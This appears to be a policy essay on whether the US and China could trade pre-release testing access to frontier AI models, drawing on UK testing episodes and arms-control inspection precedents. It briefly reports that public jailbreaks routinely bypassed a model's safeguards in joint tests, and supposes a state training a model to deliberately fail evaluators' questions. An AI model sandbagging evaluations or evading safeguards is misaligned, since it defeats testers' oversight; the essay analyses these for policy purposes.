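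A company's agreement with CAISI could name in advance the foreign governments that may see results and the conditions for a joint test. Developers accepted something close to this with Britain, since NIST announced its first agreements together with its plan to work with the British institute. A clause about China would be harder to get, and the company could still withdraw from the whole arrangement later.

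In China, the approvals come from the same state that is making the offer. The secrecy authorities can clear a document, the commerce authorities can license an export, and the CAC can approve a data transfer. A company that objected would have little chance of stopping them. But a CAC delegation can't necessarily speak for the security services, which might suspect an American tester of spying. The leadership could settle such a disagreement if it cared enough about the outcome.

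A government can generally hand on its test methods. The United States cannot hand on anything about the Seattle model itself without the developer's consent. Whether China can hand on its access to the Hangzhou model depends less on the company than on whether senior officials want the exchange, although a rival would get little from the access that the CAC now has.

### How British testers lost their early look

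Britain is the best available test of whether a government that examines its own country's models is willing to let another government examine them. It is a close American ally with long experience of handling American secrets, and its institute has more money for testing than CAISI.

In late 2024 the two institutes tested two models together before their release. They published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Claude tests also covered safeguards. Some findings were awkward for Anthropic. For example, publicly known jailbreaks routinely got past the safeguards the American testers tried.

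Each institute had its own relationship with the developers, so even this was not quite a case of one state handing on its access. The American government mainly had to coordinate the work and not object. It would have to do much more to bring Chinese evaluators to a developer that refuses to serve customers in China.

British access was still good in June 2026. A minister told Parliament that the institute had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, the next version of its most powerful hacking model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic's announcement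 said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations", which excluded every foreign tester.

A likely reason came out on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said that these were "American companies" and that the White House had applied the same policy to each new frontier model. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had said that it was working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, which suggests that Washington had a say in who got the model.

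The block was not complete, because the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, reported the test in a letter to a parliamentary committee and also acknowledged the lack of access to Anthropic's model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official's claim about a standing policy could still be true, because American testers may have finished with Astra first. The policy may also have been newer or looser than the official made it sound.

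The White House then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that Britain would keep its early access. He had lobbied for the change, and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives achieve it. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* also quotes him as saying he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models.

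### What this means for a rival

Between 2024 and September 2026 the American government reached agreements with more developers and gained a second way to access their models, but it became less willing to give its ally early access. This is evidence against the idea that domestic access makes a state willing to share. The comparison involves only one country and one ally, though, and models became much better at hacking over the same period. The restriction on the ally's access also ended within weeks of becoming public. Still, the episode shows that a government can value a model's secrets more highly as it learns what the model can do.

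The official reason for the request would apply even more strongly to China. If the White House wants to repair American computers before British testers see a powerful hacking model, it is very unlikely to let Chinese testers see it sooner. Timing alone could rule out an offer. If the government gets the Seattle model a month before release, insists on going first, and uses its full 30 days, nobody else will have time to test it before release.

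Someone could reply that arms control works differently. Britain received early access mostly as a favour between allies, while China would open its own models in exchange. States have let rivals see things that they had no reason to show an ally. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket plant in Utah and monitored what left it, while Americans did the same at a Soviet plant in Votkinsk. The United States let the inspectors in because it wanted to monitor the Soviet plant, not because it trusted the Soviet Union more than Britain.

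I think this reply is right about the general principle, so the British episode can't show that the United States would refuse China in every deal. A state can share more in exchange for something than it would out of friendship, and Britain itself gave developers skilled testing in return for its access.

American laboratories can already download many Chinese models, so to strike a bargain China would have to offer something they can't get online, such as a model that a company keeps for its own use. The danger of showing a model depends on what the visitors test. A few weeks with a hacking model might help a rival's spies break into a power company, whereas a supervised test of whether a model refuses to help make nerve gas would teach them less that they could use. A bargain on chemistry or biology therefore seems more likely than one on cyberattacks, the only subject covered by Executive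 Order 14409's threshold.

There is much less evidence about China's willingness to share access. No foreign government is publicly known to have tested an unreleased Chinese model with Beijing's help. Chinese officials have let companies publish weights, so they tolerate foreign examination of some models after launch. But publishing weights is a commercial decision made one model at a time, and officials who allow it may still refuse inspections of a model that the state considers important.

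### Making the promise believable

If both governments offer a joint test every time one of their companies prepares a frontier model, each has to judge whether the other will still be offering these tests in three years.

The political scientist James Fearon studied a related problem in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), in which a state wants to convince a possible attacker that it will fight to defend something. Saying so proves little, because a state that would back down could say the same. In Fearon's model, the defender first chooses a signal and how much it stands to lose by sending it. The other state then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender either fights or gives in.

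Fearon compared two kinds of signal, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he gives in, such as making a commitment that the public would be angry to see broken. A leader sinks costs by spending resources upfront that he can't recover whatever happens later, for instance by mobilising troops. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though it creates a greater risk of war. With either signal, leaders in the model never bluff, meaning they never send the signal and then back down when challenged.

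A promise of joint tests, like a promise to fight, can become inconvenient later. The Seattle model might prove so good at hacking that officials no longer want Chinese testers near it. The United States could tie its hands by putting the tests in a treaty or statute, so that refusing one would publicly break the law. It could also sink costs by building a secure test site and hiring the staff before China had done anything in return. Paying for the site would suggest that the government was serious at the time, but it wouldn't stop a later president from refusing to let the testers in.

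Current American arrangements do little of either. The agreements with developers are voluntary, and officials rewrote them when the administration changed. Nobody outside government published the terms of the September request, and reversing it needed no vote. But journalists reported the request within weeks of Mythos 5.1's release, and a British official confirmed it. A secret American breach of a deal with China might come out the same way, through a company or a member of Congress. That gives Beijing some protection, though it would learn of the breach only after missing a test.

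China can order the Hangzhou company to cooperate, so it has less reason to fear that a developer will ruin the deal. But outsiders can't check what else China has ordered the company to do. Officials might tell it to present a weaker model, or to train the model to fail on questions the Americans are likely to ask. The American government could try the same things, but it would need company staff to keep quiet, and they can talk to journalists or go to court.

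Jessica Weeks's *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) argues that authoritarian governments, like democracies, can bind themselves. In many authoritarian states, members of the elite can punish a leader who backs down, which makes the leader's threats credible if foreigners can see that this might happen. China would have difficulty meeting that last condition because foreign governments see little of the arguments among its leaders. Those leaders also may not care much about a broken promise to admit American testers, and some might welcome it.

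Fearon's theory also doesn't cover part of the American problem. In the theory, a leader can fight if he chooses to, and the other side doubts only whether he will. A president might sincerely want to admit Chinese testers but be unable to because the Seattle company has withdrawn from its agreement. Tying the president's hands would make this failure more embarrassing but not much less likely. To rely on the offer, Beijing would need a commitment from the company itself or a law requiring the company to take part.

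China's problem needs a different remedy, and a partial one is available if the model is open-weight. Before the joint test, the Hangzhou company could publish a hash, a short code computed from the file of weights that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. When the company released the weights a month later, American specialists could recompute the code to confirm that the file was the same. They could then rerun their questions and compare the answers with those they got in Hangzhou. Large differences would suggest that they had tested a different model in Hangzhou, although software settings can also change the answers. The check is possible only after the weights are released, so it can't be used on a model whose weights stay private.

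## What each state could demand, and what the talks have asked for

A government with little to offer can still make demands. Suppose Washington asks Beijing to let CAISI test the Hangzhou company's next model before launch, in a version with reduced safeguards. According to the baseline argument, Beijing will refuse unless Chinese testers get the same access to the Seattle company's model. Washington can't promise that, because its own testers depend on the company's consent. This prediction assumes that a rival will insist on the same kind of access in return, and that a state can offer only the access it has at home.

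### Repayment in kind

Both governments talk as if fairness required reciprocity. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to base relations on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai makes reciprocity her first principle for AI cooperation and applies it to incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

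Domestic politics gives these phrases some force. In Putnam's terms, a Chinese official who wanted to admit American testers would need the security services to ratify the visit, and they would ask what China was getting in return and suspect the Americans' motive. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. If the government proposing a limit accepts the same limit at home, its rival has some evidence that the proposal isn't a trap.

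If Washington demanded that every Chinese frontier model pass a test before release, a Chinese negotiator could also point out that Executive Order 14409 does not impose that requirement on American companies.

States have built inspections around strict reciprocity before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. All members use sensors of the same agreed resolution, and the country being observed may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. The United States and Russia have both left the treaty despite its equal terms.

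But states also trade one kind of concession for another. In the tariff deal that Washington and Beijing are negotiating, each side would lower tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, and the goods don't have to be the same. The United States might likewise get access to a Chinese model by offering something other than access to an American one.

Advanced chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer, because China wants them and the United States restricts them. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has suggested that Washington consider looser export controls in exchange for an AI safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. But better chips would help Chinese developers train stronger models, so Washington would be adding to the danger it wanted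 to learn about. American policy is also moving the other way. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips.

A rival may even agree to something without getting anything in return, because it benefits directly. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The Americans benefited because a Soviet accident could have started a war. Similarly, if American testers offered to search the Hangzhou model for hidden backdoors and share what they found, Beijing might benefit even without making a return visit. But Bucknall and colleagues note that the early links were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. Access to a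 frontier model with reduced safeguards would reveal much more.

Finally, a government may ask for something it expects its rival to refuse, so that it can blame the rival for the refusal. It can do this without any access to its own country's AI models. Such demands are compatible with the premise, which concerns what a rival will accept, but they make a state's public demands a poor guide to what it could offer in return.

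The premise is too strong. A rival wants something of comparable value in return, and access in kind is only the simplest thing to offer, because neither side then has to work out how many chips equal a week of access to a model.

### What Washington and Beijing could ask for

Even if Washington had to give the same kind of information it asked for, it could still ask for a lot. It could ask how Chinese testers work, since CAISI can describe its own practices in return. It could also propose a single exchange of named models, if the Seattle company had agreed to take part.

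The United States could not credibly ask for advance access to every Chinese frontier model, because it could not promise the same in return. American developers could refuse to take part, and Meta has no publicly known agreement with CAISSI. At most, American officials could ask Beijing to bring in the leading Chinese developers and promise to try to do the same with American ones. The demand would mostly concern closed Chinese models, since American laboratories can test the downloadable ones without permission.

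Beijing's position is strongest on documents. It could ask for documents on the Seattle model's training data and annotation rules and offer the Hangzhou company's in return, if the CAC and the company agreed. The American government has no such documents unless the Seattle company has volunteered them. Beijing's position is weaker on dangerous capabilities, because the CAC's tests mainly concern content. If China asked for the NSA's findings on hacking, it could offer little comparable in return, apart from work by institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

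Each government therefore collects information that the other doesn't collect but may want. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, as Malay Mail (2026) reported. American officials might like to see the CAC's file on the Hangzhou model's training data, to check whether it includes answers copied from the Seattle model. Chinese officials would certainly like to know how well the Seattle model can hack. The two governments could trade this information, although neither could give back the same kind it received.

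That trade would favor Beijing, because a company that had copied a rival's answers would be unlikely to say so in its filing, whereas the NSA's findings could tell Beijing a great deal. But it shows how a state's access to its own models can shape its demands without limiting them to what it already holds, since a government may most want to ask about the things it doesn't examine at home.

Either state could also make demands directly of the other's companies. For example, an American company that launched a public chatbot in mainland China would have to file its model and open test accounts. This gives China little leverage while OpenAI and Anthropic keep Chinese customers out.

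### Would a rival believe a certificate?

Washington could ask for the Chinese government's findings on the model instead of the model itself. This would spare the Hangzhou company a visit, but Washington would have to trust whoever wrote the findings.

The CAC could not certify anything about nerve gas from the present filing, so it would first have to commission a different test. Even then, American officials would want to know which version of the model the testers had used, how hard they had tried to get past its refusals, and whether they would have reported a bad result. The Chinese state wants its AI companies to succeed, and its security services might prefer not to disclose a dangerous capability.

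Beijing would have similar doubts about CAISSI, which has published little since the summer and works more and more closely with the White House. It has also published evaluations of DeepSeek's models, so Chinese officials may see it as an interested party. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have led an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman said this dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues.

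A warning that a model is dangerous would be easier to believe than an assurance that it is safe. If Beijing warned Washington that a Chinese model had learned to break into power grids, it would be admitting something embarrassing, and the Americans could immediately start checking their own grids. A government gives up nothing by certifying that its model is safe, and its rival would have to relax on the strength of that claim. Warnings can mislead too, since a government might exaggerate a danger to persuade its rival to slow down. In September, President Trump explained China's interest in AI safety in this way. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

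Better technology could reduce the need for trust. Bucknall and colleagues describe "verifiable audits", which let an outsider confirm that the reported results are accurate, and methods for checking whether a developer trained a model on a given set of data. If these techniques worked well enough, Beijing could send a result with proof that it came from a particular model. The proof would not show that the testers had asked the right questions, so the two sides would still have to agree on the test.

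### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. The organisation would inspect how each state regulates AI and certify the state's jurisdiction, rather than its companies or their individual projects. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and could stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to it. A state might have to adopt both kinds of restriction to earn its own certificate.

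International bodies for civil aviation and shipping already work on related principles, and GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* names both as models. Trager and colleagues also draw on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

The attraction for two rivals is that foreign inspectors could spend most of their time with officials. They might ask the CAC how it reviews a filing and look at a sample of its decisions, without any access to the Hangzhou company's weights. Domestic access would then matter a great deal because inspectors would be examining it directly, which would make the baseline argument close to true by design.

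A standard might require a public authority to test every frontier model for help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks before release, and give that authority the power to block dangerous models. China would meet the requirement for blocking power, since the CAC can keep a public chatbot off the market, but it would fail on what its tests cover. The United States would do well on what its tests cover and on testing skill, but because testing is voluntary, it would fail on testing every model and on the power to block. The June letter to Anthropic showed that officials can shut a model down, but an inspector would hesitate to count a disputed use of export law as a system of oversight.

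Neither country would qualify, and each would need different changes. The CAC could add tests for dangerous capabilities to its requirements without new legislation, though it would need people able to run them. The United States would probably need Congress to pass something like the American AI Security Act.

The wording of the standard could also favour one state over the other. Each would push for the version that suited it, which for China would mean mainly registration and a state's right to refuse approval, and for the United States mainly expert testing. Bucknall and colleagues point to earlier cases in which states and companies used international standards to their own advantage, though they consider Chinese misuse of the process the exception.

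Certification would bring chips back into the bargain, because a certified China could escape the scheme's restrictions on hardware. That would give Beijing a reason to accept scrutiny, which an exchange of visits does not. But Washington restricts chips partly to stay ahead, and it would have to give up some of that advantage once China met the standard. If Washington refused, Beijing could fairly conclude that the certificate was worthless. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so even a state with excellent regulators could still build dangerous AI in a military laboratory.

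### Safety work that rivals could share

A more modest demand would be for help with research. Bucknall and colleagues, who work mostly at Western universities and policy institutes, asked how much each kind of technical safety work would expose a state that did it with a rival. They considered four dangers. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technologies such as power grids, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm. They then applied these to four areas of research:

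| Area | Why sharing might be tolerable | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or ways to check a claim about a model or data centre | It can confirm claims without revealing much that is new | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents | They mostly write down what both sides already know | States shape the rules to suit their own industries |
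| Infrastructure, such as testing software or shared computers | Everyone taking part can use it and watch for misuse | A partner uses it to build harmful systems, or tampers with it |
| Evaluations of models | Tests for false or biased content reveal few secrets | Ways of drawing out a capability can help a rival improve its models |

They judged verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, without ruling out the other two. To illustrate the risk in evaluations, they note that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and that developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Similarly, an evaluator who shares a better way to elicit a model's hacking skill may help the rival make its own models better at hacking.

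Bucknall and colleagues based this ranking on reasoned judgement rather than measurement in April 2025, before models such as Mythos. They did not weigh the benefits of each area. If their reasoning holds, the tests that matter most to Washington are the hardest to share, while tests of false or biased content, which resemble much of the CAC's work, are among the easiest. Rivals might then quickly agree on tests that neither needs from the other.

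### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Chinese officials came from the CAC, the industry and science ministries and several other bodies, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The talks therefore included both the CAC, which reviews Chinese models, and the Commerce Department, which is the parent department of the American testing centre.

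The official result was modest. According to the statement, also available from The American Presidency Project, the two sides "exchanged perspectives on their respective approaches to AI safety and risk management". Ward and Grant's *US, China hold AI risk, safety talks, White House says* reported that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.

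Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes this partly to the Americans sending technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The list of Chinese agencies looks more technical than that, but those agencies could have sent diplomats.

The two governments had not held another round of that dialogue by May 2026, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. Their main agreement in the meantime came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed, without either having to show the other a model, that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

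The Trump administration started the talks again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Five days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Global Times, *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*). Before the next round, Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the sides to work on basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). They would need that definition before either could demand access to all frontier models.

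In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", along with a communication channel for incidents. China's account also included both. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a Chinese spokesperson's only comment on the name was that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected its wording. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

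Bessent was more specific on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity" but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The exchange could be limited to protocols, such as how long a test should last, or it could include evaluation methods, which are riskier to share.

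Xi met Trump at Shenzhen's airport on 18 November, and they held talks the next day. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both men favoured at least minimal limits on AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed a definition (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*, 2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

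The sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but published no timetable or detailed measures, according to Segye Ilbo's *APEC 계기 만난 트럼프·시진핑...대만·무역·AI 테이블에*. The White House had not yet issued its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting. The American delegation included Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* named no one from the CAC among the Chinese officials.

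### Why nobody has asked in public to see a model

None of these official statements, from Geneva to Shenzhen, mentions a request by either government to examine the other's models, though such a request could have stayed private. Brookings lists "the question of China's access to U.S. AI models" among the issues that the dialogue needs to address, but access could equally mean buying a service or inspecting one. China's aims are especially hard to judge. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticizes one side, apparently China, for not yet setting out a clear public agenda and so leaving the United States to shape much of it.

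The baseline argument fits this record fairly well. Both governments have testing practices that they can describe without a developer's permission, and Bessent proposed exchanging those practices. The agenda has also grown along with American access. In May 2024, the US government had no testing agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the two sides compared general approaches in their talks. By November 2026, it had agreements with five developers, and the talks had come to include testing before release.

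But models became far more capable over the same period, which gave both governments more reason to talk about tests, regardless of how much they could see of their own countries' models. Much of the agenda also has little to do with that access. Governments can promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons without inspecting a language model, and an incident channel works as long as someone tells the government what happened.

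President Trump has offered a simpler explanation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, and he put the American lead at a year or more. A leader who thinks this way would refuse to trade access even if CAISSI had a legal right to every model in the country. He would also have little reason to ask for access to Chinese models, particularly when so many are free to download.

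Diplomatic caution would produce the same agenda. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results could build trust. Bucknall and colleagues likewise rank shared protocols above joint tests, regardless of what each state can see of its own models.

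A law like the American AI Security Act would help show which of these explanations is right. If testing were compulsory, Washington could offer China similar access in return for access to Chinese models, at least if the law let it share what it learned. If American negotiators then began asking to see closed Chinese models, the limits on their own government's access had probably been holding them back. If they still asked only for best practices, the American lead or the secrecy of the tests would be the better explanation.

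## What chemical, nuclear and biological inspections show

China and the United States have already had to decide how much foreign inspectors could see of their civilian chemical, nuclear and biotechnology industries. Those decisions test the baseline argument better than ongoing AI talks do. If the argument holds, a government will have had access to an industry itself before it offered access to foreigners, and the government with more control over its companies will have offered more.

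### Chemical plants: the promise came first

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients also go into ordinary products. International inspectors therefore visit commercial plants as well as military sites. They work for the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. China and the United States signed the treaty in January 1993 and were members when it took effect in April 1997.

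Every member accepts the same rules on routine inspections. The treaty lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, from those with almost no use except in weapons (Schedule 1) to those that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3). An inspection normally lasts up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and up to 24 at a Schedule 3 plant, according to *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001). Schedule 3 plants and plants that make other organic chemicals have a combined yearly limit of three inspections plus 5% of the number of such sites a state has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 of these sites would receive at most eight inspections a year, and a state with 340 or more could receive 20.

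American officials had been inspecting chemical plants for more than twenty years when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The Environmental Protection Agency checked for pollution, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration checked working conditions, but neither could make an owner admit an international team. Congress created that power in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 21 October 1998, about eighteen months after the United States became a member. The Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain that the act let the government require declarations and on-site access from private companies. International inspectors did not visit an American commercial plant until 2000.

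The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* sets out the procedure. When the Secretariat announces a routine inspection, the National Authority, a federal office, must notify the plant's owner in writing, within six hours if possible. The notice explains why the inspectors chose the plant and gives their names. The owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason", but the government can then ask a magistrate judge for a search warrant, usually without the owner present. Executive Order 14409 provides no similar procedure for AI.

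Once inside, the inspectors can examine records, equipment and processes that bear on the treaty. They can't see prices, sales, research data or patent data unless the treaty requires it. They can take samples, but no sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States. The treaty gives the inspected state no right to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, but the U.S. Code's *National security exception* allows the president to refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

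Congress also barred employees of the environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying the international team, although an FBI agent must do so at most sites. The team normally cannot see the records that a plant keeps to comply with environmental and safety rules either. Companies presumably feared that a treaty inspection would lead to a pollution fine. The American government therefore built a separate system for foreign inspectors rather than giving them the access it already had.

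China wrote its domestic rules sooner. In December 1995 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on controlled chemicals that made companies report to the authorities and accept official inspection. This was sixteen months before the treaty took effect, but almost three years after China had signed it. Both governments signed up to international inspections before giving themselves the specific powers to carry them out. China's stronger control over industry may have helped it act faster, but didn't lead it to offer more, because the treaty fixed what everyone had to offer.

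Both countries have since hosted hundreds of inspections. The totals are a poor measure of openness because the American total includes inspections of sites where the army was destroying its own stockpile, and the Chinese total includes inspections of places where Japan abandoned chemical weapons in the Second World War.

### Nuclear sites: the tighter state offered less

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China and the United States. Its other members must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The five have no such duty, but all volunteered for some checks, partly to show the other members that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage, according to *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe,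 Sandoval and colleagues, 2009).

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states first signed a "voluntary offer" agreement with the IAEA. Under the American agreement, the government lists facilities without direct national security significance and the IAEA chooses from the list, as FAS's *Protocol to the Agreement Between the United States of America* sets out. In 2009 Uribe and colleagues counted two American facilities under safeguards, both of which stored weapons-grade material.

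In 1997 the IAEA drafted a model Additional Protocol, which asks states for much more information, including about equipment and about research that uses no nuclear material. It also introduced "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit more places to check that a state has not left anything out of its declarations. Every nuclear-weapon state adapted the model to suit itself:

| | United States | China |
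|---|---|---|
| Voluntary offer in force | December 1980 | September 1989 |
| Additional Protocol in force | January 2009 | March 2002 |
| Information reported | Everything in the model | Only work for or with states that have no nuclear weapons |
| Descriptions of buildings on nuclear sites | Yes | No |
| Complementary access | Yes | No |
| Environmental sampling over wide areas | Yes | No |
| Limits for national security | Can exclude any activity, place or information with direct national security significance | No such clause, but no visits under the protocol either |

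Both governments had strong access to their own nuclear industries before they offered anything abroad. American companies needed a federal licence to run a nuclear plant, and federal inspectors visited them. In China the state owned the industry. China had at least as much control at home as the United States but offered much less abroad, so domestic control did not predict how much each country offered. Uribe and colleagues also found that China's reports may add little, because its partner countries often have to send the IAEA the same information.

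The American offer is less generous than it looks in the table. The United States can invoke its exclusion without giving the IAEA or anyone else a reason, and Uribe and colleagues noted that it could in theory block complementary access entirely. The U.S. Code also bars inspectors from taking environmental samples at particular locations, subject to an exception. Uribe and colleagues worked at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and they readily praise their own government's example. But Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, also notes the main difference, which is that China's protocol has no provision for complementary access.

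State ownership doesn't explain the difference very well. Russia's nuclear industry also belonged to the state, and Russia also left out complementary access. But France accepted these visits, with some limits, even though the state owned most of its nuclear industry. China had a much smaller arsenal than the United States and may have felt it had more to lose from each detail an inspector noticed.

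China put its narrower promise into effect sooner. Both governments signed their protocols in 1998, and China's took effect in 2002. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010) that China was the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the domestic legal steps. The US Senate did not approve the American protocol until 2004, and the government then needed an implementing law before it could ratify. Its existing licensing powers did not cover everything in the model protocol, which extends to private research that the government neither funds nor authorises. Here again, a promise to foreigners led the American government to widen its access at home. Uribe and colleagues suggest that preparing facilities for visits also caused delay.

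The arrangements still work within their limits. The IAEA concluded that, in 2024, the material it had checked in selected facilities in all five states was still in peaceful use or had been withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### The biological inspections that Washington refused

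The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add them, and by spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a 218-page compromise text. Under it, each state would declare the laboratories and plants most useful to a weapons programme. Small international teams would visit a few of these at random and others to clear up questions about the declarations. Members could also demand an investigation if they suspected a violation.

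From the baseline argument, one would have expected the United States to support the protocol. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, was already making about 22,000 inspections a year, though many were at firms that did not make drugs. Pearson and colleagues calculated that the protocol would have added at most seven random visits a year nationwide. Each would have involved up to four people for up to two days.

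On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. According to Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, it also rejected any further effort to negotiate an agreement of this kind. Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, gave several reasons:

- Inspectors would miss too much. Making the ingredients of chemical weapons takes recognisable equipment in a limited number of plants, but almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, and perhaps tens of thousands.
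- Most visits would take place in the countries least likely to be making weapons.
- Visitors could learn trade secrets from ordinary sights. A plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, for example. A company that covered up too much might attract false accusations.
- Declarations about defences against germ weapons could expose national security information.
- Some countries wanted existing export controls abolished in return.
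- The text did not meet American constitutional requirements, so the Senate might not approve it.

The critics' best evidence on secrecy came from Mahley himself, who had told Congress in September 2000 that chemical inspections of military sites and private firms had not compromised sensitive information. He was also confident that biological inspections could be made to protect it equally well. Pearson and colleagues listed eleven reports of practice visits or trials by other countries, which they took as evidence that the risk to secrets was minimal. Britain, Switzerland and Germany, which all had large drug industries, had run some of them.

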